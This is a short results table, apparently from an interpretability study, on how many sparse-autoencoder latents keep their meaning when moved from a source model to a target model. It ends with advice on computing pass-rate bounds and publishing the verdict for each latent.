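| Text | The same 10 million tokens in both models, from 12,000 documents |
| Latents in the dictionary | 10,000, of which 1,000 were dead in the source model |
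| Latents tested | 200 live latents, chosen at random |
| Rule for passing | All four checks, with cut-offs fixed in advance |
| Pass rate of each check | Frequency 88%, overlap 75%, top examples 81%, explanation 70% |
| Verdicts | 120 passed, 30 failed, 50 undecided |
| Ceiling and floor for the whole rule | 80% and 5% |
| Corrected share | 73%, with a 95 percent interval of 63% to 84% |
| Share weighted by firings | 48% with source frequencies, 55% with target frequencies |
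| Latents needed for the intended use | 11 of 12 refusal latents passed; latent 4,071 now fires on apologies |

The researcher must compute the ceiling and floor with the complete rule, counting undecided latents the same way as in the target model. The researcher should also publish the verdict and scores for each tested latent, so that readers can look up only the latents they need, such as those for legal terms, or recompute the share with stricter cut-offs.
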